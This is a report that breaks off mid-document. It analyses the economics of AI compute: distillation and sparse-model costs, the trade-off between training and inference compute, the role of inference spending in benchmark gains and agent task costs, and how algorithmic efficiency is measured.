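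The teacher adds two costs, its own training and the work of producing probabilities for the student. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, write out the full cost, which simplifies to:

**Total FLOP = 6 × student size × student tokens + 2 × teacher size × student tokens + 6 × teacher size × teacher tokens**

Suppose an 8-billion-parameter student learns from 1 trillion tokens, and its teacher is the 70-billion-parameter model from before. Training the student takes 0.5 × 10²³ FLOP, running the teacher takes 1.4 × 10²³, and training the teacher took 5.9 × 10²³. A developer that already owns the teacher only needs to run it and train the student. If a developer has stored the teacher's probabilities from an earlier project, it only needs to train the student, which takes 6% of the total compute.

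Busbridge and colleagues trained students and teachers of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters to see when distillation is more efficient than ordinary training. With enough compute, ordinary training always catches up. Below that point distillation is more efficient, but only if the teacher already exists or has other uses. A developer that has to train a teacher for a single student gets a better student by spending all the compute on ordinary training instead.

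Most of the saving from distillation comes from sharing the teacher model's cost. One expensive teacher serves customers and also trains several cheap student models, each of which looks less expensive than it is if the teacher's cost is left out. A stronger teacher doesn't always produce a better student. Past some point, the student can no longer imitate the teacher well, and the student's loss rises.

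These results apply to developers that can see the teacher's probabilities. A company that trains on text from a competitor's model usually gets only the finished answers, and it pays the competitor's price per token instead of the cost of the compute. Whether distillation explains much of the fall in market prices depends on how many cheap models were made by distillation.

### Sparse models

Mixture-of-experts models save FLOP by using only a few blocks of their network, called experts, for each token. The total number of parameters, including the inactive ones, still largely determines how much the model can learn.

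*Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) compared mixture-of-experts models at five training budgets. At every budget, sparser models, which use a smaller share of their parameters at a time, did best with more total parameters and fewer active ones, and they reached a lower loss. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025), from researchers at Tencent, found that the best share of active parameters falls as models grow. *Towards Principled Design of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models under Memory and Inference Constraints* (2026) reports that activating more of the model improves it, but its comparison holds total size constant instead of training compute, so the models that activate more parameters also use more FLOP on each token.

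A developer can get cheaper tokens from a sparse model without extra training compute, but the provider needs more memory to serve it. *Parameters vs FLOPs* (2025) cites earlier work showing that extra experts can raise the cost of inference even when they barely affect the cost of training.

The hypothetical chip introduced earlier (10¹⁵ FLOP and 3 × 10¹² bytes per second) shows how. A dense model with 70 billion parameters needs 3.5 times as many FLOP per token as a sparse model with 280 billion parameters, of which 20 billion are active. But when a batch contains hundreds of requests, different tokens use different experts, so the chip has to read nearly all of the sparse model's 280 billion parameters at every step.

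| Requests in the batch | Dense model, chip time per token | Sparse model, chip time per token |
|---|---|---|
| 333 | 0.14 milliseconds | 0.56 milliseconds |
| 1,333 | 0.14 milliseconds | 0.14 milliseconds |
| 4,667 | 0.14 milliseconds | 0.04 milliseconds |

*Short prompts only. Spreading the model over several chips leaves the chip time per token unchanged in this simple calculation.*

A sparse model is therefore cheaper to run than the dense model only above a certain number of simultaneous requests. A large provider gets the full 3.5-fold saving, while a small one may pay more than it would for the dense model.

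### Thinking longer and trying again

A developer can also do the reverse: spend less on training and let a weaker model use more compute on each task, either by reasoning for longer or by producing many answers and keeping the best. If a model solves a problem with probability p, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A small model that solves a problem 10% of the time would solve it about 65% of the time with ten attempts, provided there is a way to identify the correct answer.

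Villalobos and Atkinson estimated how much compute various techniques can shift between training and inference, in either direction, without changing performance. They counted only the range in which saving 1% of one kind of compute requires less than a 6% increase in the other.

| Technique | Largest change in training compute | Largest change in inference compute | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
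| Overtraining | 16-fold | 5-fold | Language models |
| Pruning (removing parameters after training) | About 10-fold | About 10-fold | Image models |
| Searching through possible moves | 40-fold | 40-fold | The board game Hex |
| Many attempts, answers costly to check | 10-fold | 28-fold | Programming problems |
| Many attempts, answers cheap to check | 1,000-fold | 1,000,000-fold | Programming problems |

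The last row extrapolates over twice the range of the data, and Villalobos and Atkinson have low confidence in it. On easier mathematics problems, extra attempts eventually stopped helping, even with perfect checking.

Pruning takes extra training compute because the developer removes a fifth of the parameters, retrains the rest and repeats. Pruning a model to a tenth of its original size this way takes about 4.5 times the training compute. Pruning probably adds little to the savings from overtraining, since both work by shrinking the model. Villalobos and Atkinson expected combinations of techniques to reduce inference compute by at most a factor of 100 to 1,000 on most tasks.

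One of their examples hasn't held up well. They suggested that a developer could match Chinchilla with a tenth of the inference compute by using a hundred times as much training compute. Under the scaling-law constants that Besiroglu and colleagues published the following year, a model a tenth of Chinchilla's size is too small to match it, however much data it is trained on.

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, a newer comparison from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), also finds that models with more training compute need fewer tokens at inference. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, models with a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million tokens, compared with 111,300. MIRI calls this a difference of 1.4 orders of magnitude, but the ratio is 14, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude. The difference in inference compute is probably smaller, because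 a model with less training compute usually has fewer parameters. If parameter count scales with the square root of training compute, generating 14 times as many tokens takes only about 4.5 times the FLOP.

Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* gives a similar rate, where using ten times the inference compute is equivalent to using about 3 to 10 times the pretraining compute. The estimate relies partly on Villalobos and Atkinson, so it isn't independent confirmation.

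Reinforcement learning can lower the cost of an answer by teaching a model to reach it in fewer tokens. If it cuts the answers of a 70-billion-parameter model from 20,000 tokens to 10,000, each answer takes 1.4 × 10¹⁵ fewer FLOP, and an extra 10²³ FLOP of reinforcement learning saves as much compute as it used after about 71 million answers. Anthropic made Claude's reasoning much less wordy between Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4, as Epoch AI notes, though outsiders don't know what that cost.

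The philosopher Toby Ord estimated the exchange rate between reinforcement learning and inference compute from a chart that OpenAI published with its first reasoning model, o1. A hundred times more inference compute raised the score on AIME from about 20% to 80%, but a hundred times more reinforcement learning raised it only from 33% to 66%. At that rate, cutting inference compute tenfold while keeping the same score requires about a hundred times more reinforcement learning. This is practical while reinforcement learning is a small share of training compute. At a 1% share, a hundredfold increase only doubles the total. Epoch AI doubts the estimate because the chart has few points and no numbers on its compute axis. In smaller experiments, a better algorithm more than doubled the gain from the same increase in reinforcement learning.

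Letting a model make repeated attempts at a task seems to make long training more important. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, chose model size, training data and number of attempts together, within fixed budgets for training and inference. A smaller model gets more attempts for the same inference budget, so the best choice was much smaller and trained for much longer than the Chinchilla rule recommends. On a word-prediction test, a model with 37 million parameters and about 27 attempts scored 49.9%. The best model with Chinchilla proportions had 455 million parameters, got about two attempts and scored 27.3%.

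The small models did better than the larger ones on all eight tasks, and they kept their lead after further training on three of the tasks. But every model had under a billion parameters, and some of the winning scores were below 2%. The scoring also counts a problem as solved if any attempt is right, which makes small models look better than they are when answers are difficult to check.

### Splitting the budget

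In the same Epoch AI essay, Erdil argues that developers should spend roughly equal amounts on training and inference. Suppose a developer uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for inference, and can exchange a tenfold increase in one for a tenfold cut in the other. Using 10 units for each gives customers the same performance for 20 units in total instead of 101.

The general rule allows for uneven exchange rates. If training compute has to rise by t orders of magnitude to save i orders of magnitude of inference compute, a small move along the curve adds an amount proportional to t × training spending and saves an amount proportional to i × inference spending. Total spending is lowest when the two are equal, which puts the training share at:

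**Training share = i ÷ (i + t)**

The training share is 50% when the exchange is one-to-one. In the worked example, the first halving of the model cuts inference compute by 0.30 orders of magnitude and adds 0.11 to training, which gives a training share of 72%. The second halving cuts inference by the same amount but adds 0.61 to training, which gives 33%. Both shares put training and inference compute within a factor of three of each other, even though the exchange rate is five times worse for the second halving. The totals in the earlier table are consistent with this. At 10 trillion tokens, the half-size model uses 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP for training and 7.0 × 10²³ for inference.

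The rule fails once the developer has used up the possible exchanges. Near that limit, even a huge increase in training compute saves almost no inference compute, and spending on a popular model's inference can then grow far beyond spending on its training. In *Train once, deploy many*, Epoch AI likewise expects diminishing returns outside a limited range. Erdil mentions other complications, such as memory limits during inference and the falling price of compute, which favors buying compute later rather than up front. The argument also covers only a given model's training and use, not the experiments that make up much of developers' budgets.

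### Telling a shift in allocation from an algorithmic gain

When a developer publishes a model's size and number of training tokens, an outsider can check whether the scaling law already predicted the result. Suppose a new model with 35 billion parameters matches the old one with 70 billion. If the new model trained on 3.6 trillion tokens, the scaling law predicts the match, and the improvement comes entirely from allocation. If it trained on only 1.4 trillion, it used 2.6 times less training compute than the law predicts for that size, which is a 2.6-fold algorithmic gain. At 2 trillion tokens, the algorithmic gain is 1.8-fold and allocation accounts for the rest of the improvement.

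This test tends to underestimate the contribution of better methods. Sardana and colleagues give the example of the small Llama models, whose training data grew from 1 trillion tokens to 2 trillion and then 15 trillion over three generations. Meta also changed the architecture and the quality of the data. The usual formula overstates the benefit of very long training, so it overestimates how much of the improvement came from the quantity of data.

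Distillation biases the test in the other direction. In the example with the 8-billion-parameter student, an analyst who leaves out the teacher counts only a sixteenth of the compute and may mistake the difference for an algorithmic gain. A small model may be distilled if it appears soon after a much larger one from the same developer, or if its performance is uneven. Epoch AI finds that heavily distilled models seem more brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks, so a small model that matches its predecessor on well-known benchmarks but not on unfamiliar work hasn't fully replaced it.

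Overtraining and distillation both produce a new model, so neither can explain a price cut on an unchanged model, such as OpenAI's cut for GPT-5.6 Luna. Developers with small training budgets can use a published method but can't afford heavy overtraining. If several of them soon offer the same performance at the same new price, without a teacher model to distill from, a better method is the likelier cause of the price cut.

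For most proprietary models, the developer publishes neither the number of parameters nor the number of training tokens, so a new small model at a tenth of the old price is consistent with either explanation.

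## How much progress was bought with more inference spending

A model that reasons for longer usually scores higher, so benchmark scores can rise simply because more is spent on each run. To measure this effect, analysts compare how fast scores rise overall with how fast they rise at a fixed cost per run. The closer the two rates are, the more of the progress came from better models rather than higher spending.

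The split between spending and model improvement can be ambiguous even with perfect data. Suppose last year's best model scores 50% for $1 and 55% for $10, and this year's scores 60% for $1 and 80% for $10. A buyer who goes from $1 on the old model to $10 on the new one gains 30 points. If the buyer switches models first, the switch adds 10 points and the extra money adds 20. If the buyer raises the budget first, the money adds 5 points and the switch adds 25. Spending accounts for two thirds of the gain in the first case and a sixth in the second, because extra money raises the new model's score much more than the old model's.

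### Scores at a fixed price

Gundlach and colleagues ran this test on the same benchmark prices they used to estimate falling costs. Their first regression measures how fast scores rise, and the second adds the price of running the benchmark:

**Log-odds of score = constant + trend × time + error**

**Log-odds of score = constant + trend at fixed price × time + price effect × log price + error**

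The second regression avoids the ambiguity by assuming that spending ten times as much adds the same amount to the log-odds at every date. The drop from the first trend to the second is the part of progress that accompanied higher prices. Gundlach and colleagues fitted both regressions separately to all models, to those on the cost-performance frontier, and to those that set a new record. They used three benchmarks: GPQA Diamond, a practice version of the AIME mathematics exam, and SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems from real software projects.

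| Benchmark | Models | Observations | Yearly trend | Trend at fixed price | Effect of ten times the price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Cost-performance frontier | 53 | 1.30 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| | All | 138 | 0.96 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| | Record-holders | 7 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.02 |
| AIME (practice version) | Cost-performance frontier | 42 | 2.60 | 2.20 | 1.50 |
| | All | 109 | 2.60 | 2.00 | 1.20 |
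| | Record-holders | 5 | 2.50 | 3.30 | −1.50 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Cost-performance frontier | 13 | 1.10 | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| | All | 21 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.55 |
| | Record-holders | 5 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.30 |

*All effects are in log-odds. The last column assumes base-10 logarithms of price, the only reading under which the published coefficients are consistent with each other.*

For models on the GPQA Diamond frontier, controlling for price cuts the trend by 48%, from 1.30 to 0.68 log-odds per year. A score of 50% would rise to 79% in a year without the control and to 66% with it. The cut is only 15% on AIME and 19% on SWE-bench Verified, and the latter figure is very uncertain because it rests on 13 observations.

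The coefficients suggest that GPQA Diamond stands out because the price of a run rose much faster in its sample than in the other two. The drop in the trend equals the price effect multiplied by the yearly growth in log price, so a drop of 0.62 and a price effect of 0.57 on GPQA Diamond imply that the price of a run grew roughly 12-fold a year. On AIME and SWE-bench Verified, it only about doubled. A sample with a different mix of cheap and expensive models could give a different share of progress from spending. Extra money bought more on AIME, where ten times the price raises a score of 50% to 82%, compared with 64% on GPQA Diamond. Gundlach and colleagues instead suggest that reinforcement learning helped more on AIME and SWE-bench Verified, and that it doesn't directly raise the cost of inference.

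Across the seven models that set a GPQA Diamond record, controlling for price leaves the trend unchanged (a ratio of 1.00), which is evidence against the claim that half of progress was bought. This is because the models priced above the general trend did not also score above trend. With only seven models, the estimate is imprecise. Its standard error allows a true ratio between about 0.7 and 1.3, which is compatible with spending having bought up to 30% of the gain, but not half. Record scores can also only go up, which makes the fit with time look tighter than it would for an ordinary sample.

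Samples as small as those of the record-holders can support little. In the AIME sample, the estimated price effect, taken literally, means that spending ten times as much lowers a score of 50% to 18%. The GPQA result doesn't show that extra spending did nothing for the records. But the "half" estimate describes the wider group of efficient models on one benchmark, and the regressions don't extend it to the frontier of capability. Gundlach and colleagues compare the uncontrolled record trend (1.00) with the fixed-price trend of the wider group (0.68). The record trend is 48% faster, which would put the share of progress bought with more spending at about a third, but the comparison mixes two different groups of models.

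The best score available on GPQA Diamond under a tight price limit levelled off. On AIME and SWE-bench Verified, the limit made little difference. A $0.10 run reached about the same AIME score as a $1.00 run had three months earlier.

The cost of frontier performance still rose 3- to 18-fold a year. In an extreme case, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task running its o3 model on the ARC-AGI puzzles. Gundlach and colleagues worry that if this continues, only large organisations will be able to afford the best performance, and academic groups will struggle even to measure it.

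### Longer answers from reinforcement learning

In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Toby Ord (2025) reaches a stronger conclusion by comparing Claude Sonnet 3.7, which can reason before answering, with the October 2024 version of Sonnet 3.5. He assumes that Anthropic made the first from the second by adding reinforcement learning. He draws a line through the reasoning model's scores at different answer lengths and measures how far the older model falls below it. That gap is the improvement from reinforcement learning at the same answer length, and he credits the rest of the gain to longer answers.

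| Benchmark | Gain at the same length | Further gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| AIME (practice version) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On MATH, the longest answers used about 30 times as many tokens, so each cost about 30 times as much. An earlier analysis by Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI split the gain about evenly between training and reasoning. They estimated the training share by comparing the older model to Sonnet 3.7 with reasoning switched off. Ord points out that even then Sonnet 3.7 wrote answers about twice as long, so some of the gain they credited to training came from extra tokens.

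Ord's shares depend on the order of the steps, like the 30 points in the invented example. He measures the effect of training on short answers, where it is small. If someone had made the old model write 30 times as much and it had scored no better, training would account for all 34 points on MATH, because the extra tokens would have been useless without it. Ord himself says reinforcement learning makes long answers productive. His figures show that users have to pay for the extra tokens to get most of the benefit, but not that they could have bought the same benefit from the older model.

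Longer answers matter in Ord's argument because, unlike training, they add to the cost of every use. He estimates that the first reasoning models added only about 1% to the cost of training.

In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Ord argues that developers can't easily avoid this cost by training more, because OpenAI's o1 chart suggested to him that ten times as much reinforcement learning helps only about as much as using three times as many tokens. He sees the same pattern in OpenAI's comparisons of later models. To match GPT-5 on SWE-bench and GPQA Diamond, o3 needs about three times as many tokens, which is what he would expect if GPT-5 had ten times as much reinforcement learning. Once reinforcement learning takes as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase in it multiplies the whole training bill by 5.5. He expects progress after that to depend mainly on longer answers.

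The comparison between o3 and GPT-5 also supports the opposing view. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, four months after o3, and could match o3's score with a third of the tokens.

### What an hour of an agent's work costs

Cost per task matters most for AI agents, which work through a task in many steps and use tools such as a web browser or a programming environment. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, rates agents by the length of task they can handle. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

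These horizons have grown exponentially, and Ord (2025) asks in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* whether costs have grown with them. He divides the cost of an attempt by the hours a human expert would need for the same task, so a $20 attempt at a task that takes an expert two hours has an hourly cost of $10.

METR doesn't publish a suitable cost for each model, because it runs agents until their performance stops improving, and often well past that. Ord therefore read the figures off a METR chart that shows the time horizon at each level of spending. On that chart, a human software engineer costs $120 an hour. For each agent, he marked the point where its hourly rate is lowest, which he calls the sweet spot. Beyond that point, longer tasks cost more per hour.

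| Worker | Task | Cost per human hour of work |
|---|---|---|
| Human engineer | Any length | $120 |
| Grok 4 | Sweet spot | $0.40 |
| Grok 4 | Start of its final plateau | $13 |
| GPT-5 | About 45 minutes | $13 |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours | $120 |
| o3 | Sweet spot | $40 |
| o3 | 1.5 hours, its full horizon | $350 |

By these figures, GPT-5 costs about $10 to run on a 45-minute task and $240 on a two-hour one, so a task less than three times as long costs about 24 times as much. An agent fails half the tasks at its time horizon. If failures were independent and easy to spot, each completed task would cost twice the amount in the table, or $700 per human hour for o3.

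Agents with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs, both at the sweet spot and near the plateau. Ord calls this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially, and he expects practical use to fall further and further behind METR's headline trend. The evidence is thin, because the chart covers only a few models, none newer than GPT-5, and Ord did not plot hourly cost against release date. With so few agents, the correlation could simply mean that OpenAI's models have both long horizons and high prices. METR also seems to have estimated the prices of OpenAI's reasoning models from o1's, so their true costs could be several times lower.

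The curves also understate what agents could achieve on small budgets. An agent that expects a large budget may spend its first dollars exploring and submit its answer only at the end, as some of the models on Ord's chart do. In a review of capability metrics, METR (2026) notes that a worker plans differently for a day than for a week, so agents and humans should both know their budget in advance.

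### How long a task stays expensive

In its reply, Epoch AI agrees with Ord that reinforcement learning opens up new tasks largely by making long outputs useful, and that the user then pays for those outputs. It also agrees that, for tasks a model can already solve with enough tokens, extra inference often costs less than extra reinforcement learning. But it objects that every model in Ord's analysis of METR's tasks was among the best available when it came out, so a chart of these models can't show how fast old capabilities get cheaper.

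Epoch AI estimates that decline in cost at very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. If an agent can first build a web interface for a complex economic model for $50,000, at the faster rate the same work would cost $5,000 after a year and $500 after two. At the slower rate it would cost $2,000 after two years.

The same rates give the delay between a capability's first appearance and the point at which it becomes affordable:

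**Delay in years = log(launch cost ÷ affordable cost) ÷ log(yearly fall in price)**

By Ord's figures, o3 costs $350 an hour at its full time horizon, 2.9 times as much as the human engineer. If prices for agent work fall fivefold a year, another model will match o3's performance at the human rate in about eight months, or in less than six if they fall tenfold. Even if these figures are right, the extra cost for that task would be short-lived.

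But the delay can grow from one generation to the next. Suppose the hourly cost of the best agent at launch triples every year while the price of any fixed task falls fivefold a year. Each year's new capability then takes about eight months longer to become affordable than the previous year's. Users who wait for the price to fall to the human rate would see 12 months of progress spread over 20, or about 60% of the speed at which the best agents improve. The tripling is hypothetical because Ord's chart lacks the dates needed to measure the real rate. Any given task can therefore soon get cheap, as Epoch AI argues, while affordable capability still advances more slowly than the best available capability, as Ord expects.

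Epoch AI acknowledges that distilled models' strong benchmark scores may have inflated its rate, so the delay for real work could be longer than these calculations suggest.

### Bigger tasks and more expensive work

Ryan Greenblatt raises a different objection in Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* (2026). An agent's bill can rise because it takes on bigger tasks, which would also cost more if humans did them. Suppose one agent does a one-hour task for $12 and its successor does an eight-hour task for $96. The bill has grown eightfold, but each agent costs a tenth as much as an engineer paid $120 an hour to do the same task. Greenblatt would count this as a more capable model doing more work. He attributes a gain to inference scaling only if the agent's cost rises relative to the human cost.

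This distinction matters for forecasts because an agent whose cost rises from 10% to 100% of a human's has used up its cost advantage. If the cost instead stays at 10% as tasks get longer, task length can keep growing indefinitely without making the agent uneconomic.

Greenblatt expects an agent's cost to rise in proportion to task length at first, then faster as the agent nears the limit of its ability. With a better model, cost stays proportional up to longer tasks. He suspects most progress in 2025 was of this kind, with exceptions such as the systems that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. However, he invented the data in his charts to illustrate the idea, so they are not evidence that agents' costs kept pace with human costs.

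Ord says, as background, that tokens per task grew about 100,000-fold over seven years, while feasible tasks grew from a few seconds of human work to a few hours. If that means three seconds and three hours, task length grew 3,600-fold and tokens per hour of human work grew nearly 30-fold, or 1.6-fold a year. On this very rough estimate, longer tasks explain most, but not all, of the growth in tokens. The effect on cost is unclear, because models also got larger and computing got cheaper.

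A better check would compare the cost of running agents with human wages on tasks of different lengths, but the result depends on which runs are included. Counting only successful runs selects the long tasks that happen to suit the model, which probably need less effort than their length suggests. It also leaves out the money spent on failures. If an agent attempts a task ten times at $20 each and succeeds twice, each successful run costs $20, but the buyer spends $100 per success. An analyst who looked only at successes could find that long tasks cost no more relative to human wages than short ones, even if agents were wasting more and more money on failed attempts at the long ones.

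### Where the two sides disagree

Much of the dispute arises because analysts measure different things. METR's review of metrics distinguishes the score at a fixed budget, which the fixed-price regressions use; the budget needed for a fixed score, which Epoch AI uses; and the cost relative to a human, which Ord and Greenblatt use. These measures would lead to the same conclusion if each new model cut the cost of every score by the same factor. METR sees some reason to think that new models instead bring the largest gains at high budgets, where they reach scores that older models could hardly reach at any price.

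Ord and Greenblatt do disagree about facts. Ord reads METR's chart as showing that agents with longer horizons cost more per human hour, while Greenblatt suspects the ratio has mostly held steady. They also differ on whether newer models do better at every budget. Greenblatt assumes in his charts that they do, but Ord finds on a second METR chart, measured in tokens, that o1 outperforms o3 and GPT-5 when the token budget is small. Settling both questions would take data on more models, including actual prices and release dates.

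Ord and Epoch AI disagree about how much further reinforcement learning can go. If better algorithms have raised its returns, as Epoch AI thinks likely, training can replace more inference than Ord expects.

### What newer models do with larger budgets

The most systematic recent evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute's *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested three successive models from Anthropic and three from OpenAI, all released between May 2025 and March 2026. They gave every model far more tokens than usual and let it submit answers repeatedly.

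Token limits had already been rising. On FrontierMath, evaluators first allowed 100,000 tokens per problem and later a million, and McFadyen and colleagues allowed ten million. The table gives the average gain from their higher limits. The last column converts this to the gain per tenfold increase in tokens, so that the benchmarks can be compared.

| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Limit tested | Average gain | Gain per tenfold increase |
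|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points | 6.3 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points | about 9 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points | 1 point |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points | 0.1 points |

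TerminalBench scores look insensitive to spending only because the limit rose by little more than a third. All six models were still improving on it at ten million tokens. All ten models in a related set of hacking exercises were also still improving, at limits of up to 50 million tokens. On HealthBench, extra tokens made almost no difference. The share of a score that money can buy therefore depends heavily on the task, and the share measured on GPQA Diamond is a poor guide to the share in programming or medicine.

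McFadyen and colleagues then compared model generations on reach (how many tasks a model can solve in at least two of its attempts), reliability (how often it solves them) and efficiency (how many output tokens a solution takes). Newer models had greater reach on all six benchmarks in this analysis and were more reliable on five. They used fewer tokens per solution on four, with no clear change on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam.

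This analysis also has a selection effect, because newer models solve harder tasks, which may take more tokens and so hide real savings. McFadyen and colleagues repeated the analysis with only the tasks that every model could solve and got broadly the same pattern.

Epoch AI's example, in which a later model reached the same score with about a ninth of the tokens, compared an older model on high reasoning effort with a newer one on low effort. The FrontierMath result seems to conflict with this, but McFadyen and colleagues kept every model on a high setting and counted tokens only for solved problems, using just 12 problems. A new model can match the old score for much less money and still be no cheaper to run on its highest setting.

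These results support part of each side's case. The newer models solved tasks that the older ones could not, even with the same enormous budgets, so more spending alone would not have produced the progress. But much of the newer models' advantage appeared only at large budgets, so a user has to pay for many tokens to get it, as Ord argues. The study compares tokens instead of dollars, so it doesn't show whether the newer models' tokens cost more. In half the runs on the main benchmarks, the software gave the model feedback on whether each answer was right, which paying customers usually don't have. On Humanity's Last Exam, higher limits added 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it.

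In *Expenditure Horizon*, METR (2026) tested newer models on a research task by having agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. From interviews with two frequent contributors, METR estimated that each 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500. It then ran six agent trials, spending more than $10,000, and looked for the budget at which a human would achieve as much as the agent, which it calls the expenditure horizon.

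The apparent progress of two 2025 models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, disappeared when METR retested their final programs, so their spending had bought nothing. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements. Their expenditure horizons, the spending levels beyond which a person was better value than the agent, were in the thousands of dollars and at most about $3,000. At METR's estimate of human costs, $3,000 corresponds to a speedup of just over 1%. That estimate is very uncertain, and the agents may have trained on NanoGPT beforehand, in which case these results would overstate their performance on unfamiliar problems.

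Experiments on rented chips made up about 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, so free tokens would have lowered the cost of those runs by only 10% to 30%. METR thinks a better setup would have needed fewer experiments.

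## Measuring algorithmic efficiency in training

Progress that higher spending per task did not buy came from better models. A model can be better because its developer used more training compute, or because the developer got more out of each FLOP. Researchers combine the two in a quantity called effective compute:

**Effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency**

Physical compute is the number of FLOP the chips carry out. Algorithmic efficiency is defined as 1 for the methods in use at a chosen starting date. If a developer can now use 10²⁴ FLOP to match a model that would have taken 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP with the starting methods, algorithmic efficiency has risen to 3. "Algorithmic" is meant loosely here and covers the design of the network, the training procedure and usually the choice of data.

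Analysts measure gains in algorithmic efficiency by picking a level of performance and comparing the training compute that models needed to reach it at two dates. The price of running a model doesn't fall in proportion to training compute. If a developer achieves a ninefold reduction in training compute by shrinking the model and its training data by the same factor, the model is a third as large, and FLOP per token fall only threefold.

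### The first measurement

The method goes back to Hernandez and Brown's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). Their baseline was AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that started the current wave of interest in neural networks. They trained later networks, mostly from public code, and recorded how much compute each needed to match AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures.

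By 2019, the most efficient network needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet to train to the same accuracy. It made 22 times fewer passes through the training images, and each pass took half the arithmetic. Efficiency improved about 1.7-fold a year.

The figure is sensitive to small choices. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and if its developers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown also changed the learning-rate schedules of the newer networks, which often raised the measured efficiency two- to fourfold.

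"Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks" estimates that effective compute in the largest AI experiments grew 7.5-million-fold between 2012 and 2018, the product of a 300,000-fold rise in physical compute and a 25-fold gain in efficiency. It also compares savings in dollars with savings in compute. In a public contest, the cost of training an image classifier to a set accuracy fell 184-fold in less than a year, from $2,323 to $12.60, while the paper measured only a tenfold saving in FLOP for the same accuracy. The rest of the fall in cost came from better chips, cheaper cloud rental and higher utilisation.

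### A single rate for language models

Retraining every important language model would cost too much, so *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) uses published results. It covers 231 models from 2012 to 2023 with known size, training data and perplexity on one of three standard text collections. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

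They then fitted a version of the Chinchilla scaling law in which parameters and data become more useful each year:

**Loss = A ÷ (parameters × parameter efficiency)^α + B ÷ (training tokens × data efficiency)^β**

Both efficiencies grow exponentially with the publication date. Because training compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, the two growth factors multiply. If parameters became 1.2 times as useful each year and data became 2.25 times as useful, effective compute from a fixed number of FLOP would grow 2.7-fold a year.

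Ho and colleagues compared about 90 versions of this formula by how well each predicted the performance of models left out of the fit. In their preferred version, the compute needed to reach a given performance halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This equals an efficiency gain of 2.7-fold a year (interval 1.8 to 6.4), usually rounded to threefold.

Ho and colleagues extrapolated from 2014 to 2023 and estimated a total efficiency gain of about 22,000-fold. They used a rate averaged over ten versions of the formula, which was slightly faster than doubling every 8.4 months. Doubling every 8.4 months would give only about 7,400-fold over nine years. No later model in their data matched an earlier one using even 10,000 times less compute, and they warned that some new methods might save little or nothing on small models.

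Physical compute grew about a million-fold over the same years. In logs, that makes up 58% of the growth in effective compute.

### Shapley values

Ho and colleagues also asked how much of the improvement in perplexity came from compute and how much from algorithms. The answer can depend on which change is counted first, as it did when a buyer raised the budget and switched models. Shapley values, a method from game theory, address this by averaging each change's contribution over every possible order.

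Suppose an old model has a perplexity of 100. More compute alone would lower it to 60, better algorithms alone to 80, and both together to 30.

| Order | Credit to compute | Credit to algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Compute first | 40 (100 to 60) | 30 (60 to 30) |
| Algorithms first | 50 (80 to 30) | 20 (100 to 80) |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **45** | **25** |

Compute gets 64% of the credit and algorithms 36%. Compute alone would save 40 points and algorithms alone would save 20, while another 10 points are saved only when both change. The Shapley value splits those 10 points equally, which is a reasonable convention, but no experiment could show that this is the true split.

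Ho and colleagues attributed 81% of the improvement between a 2012 network and GPT-3 to more parameters and data, and 19% to algorithms. Algorithms accounted for 41% of the improvement between the 2012 network and a 2016 one, but only 5% between an early transformer from 2018 and GPT-2 in 2019. Across all the pairs of models, scaling accounted for roughly 60% to 95%. Ho and colleagues think algorithms' share shrank mainly because spending on compute grew rapidly.

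Nearly all of the algorithmic share was data efficiency. In the GPT-3 comparison, data efficiency accounted for 17 points and parameter efficiency for only 2. This matters for prices because needing less data makes training cheaper but not inference, unless the developer uses the saving to overtrain a smaller model. The fit also can't separate better use of data from better data.

### What experiments could account for

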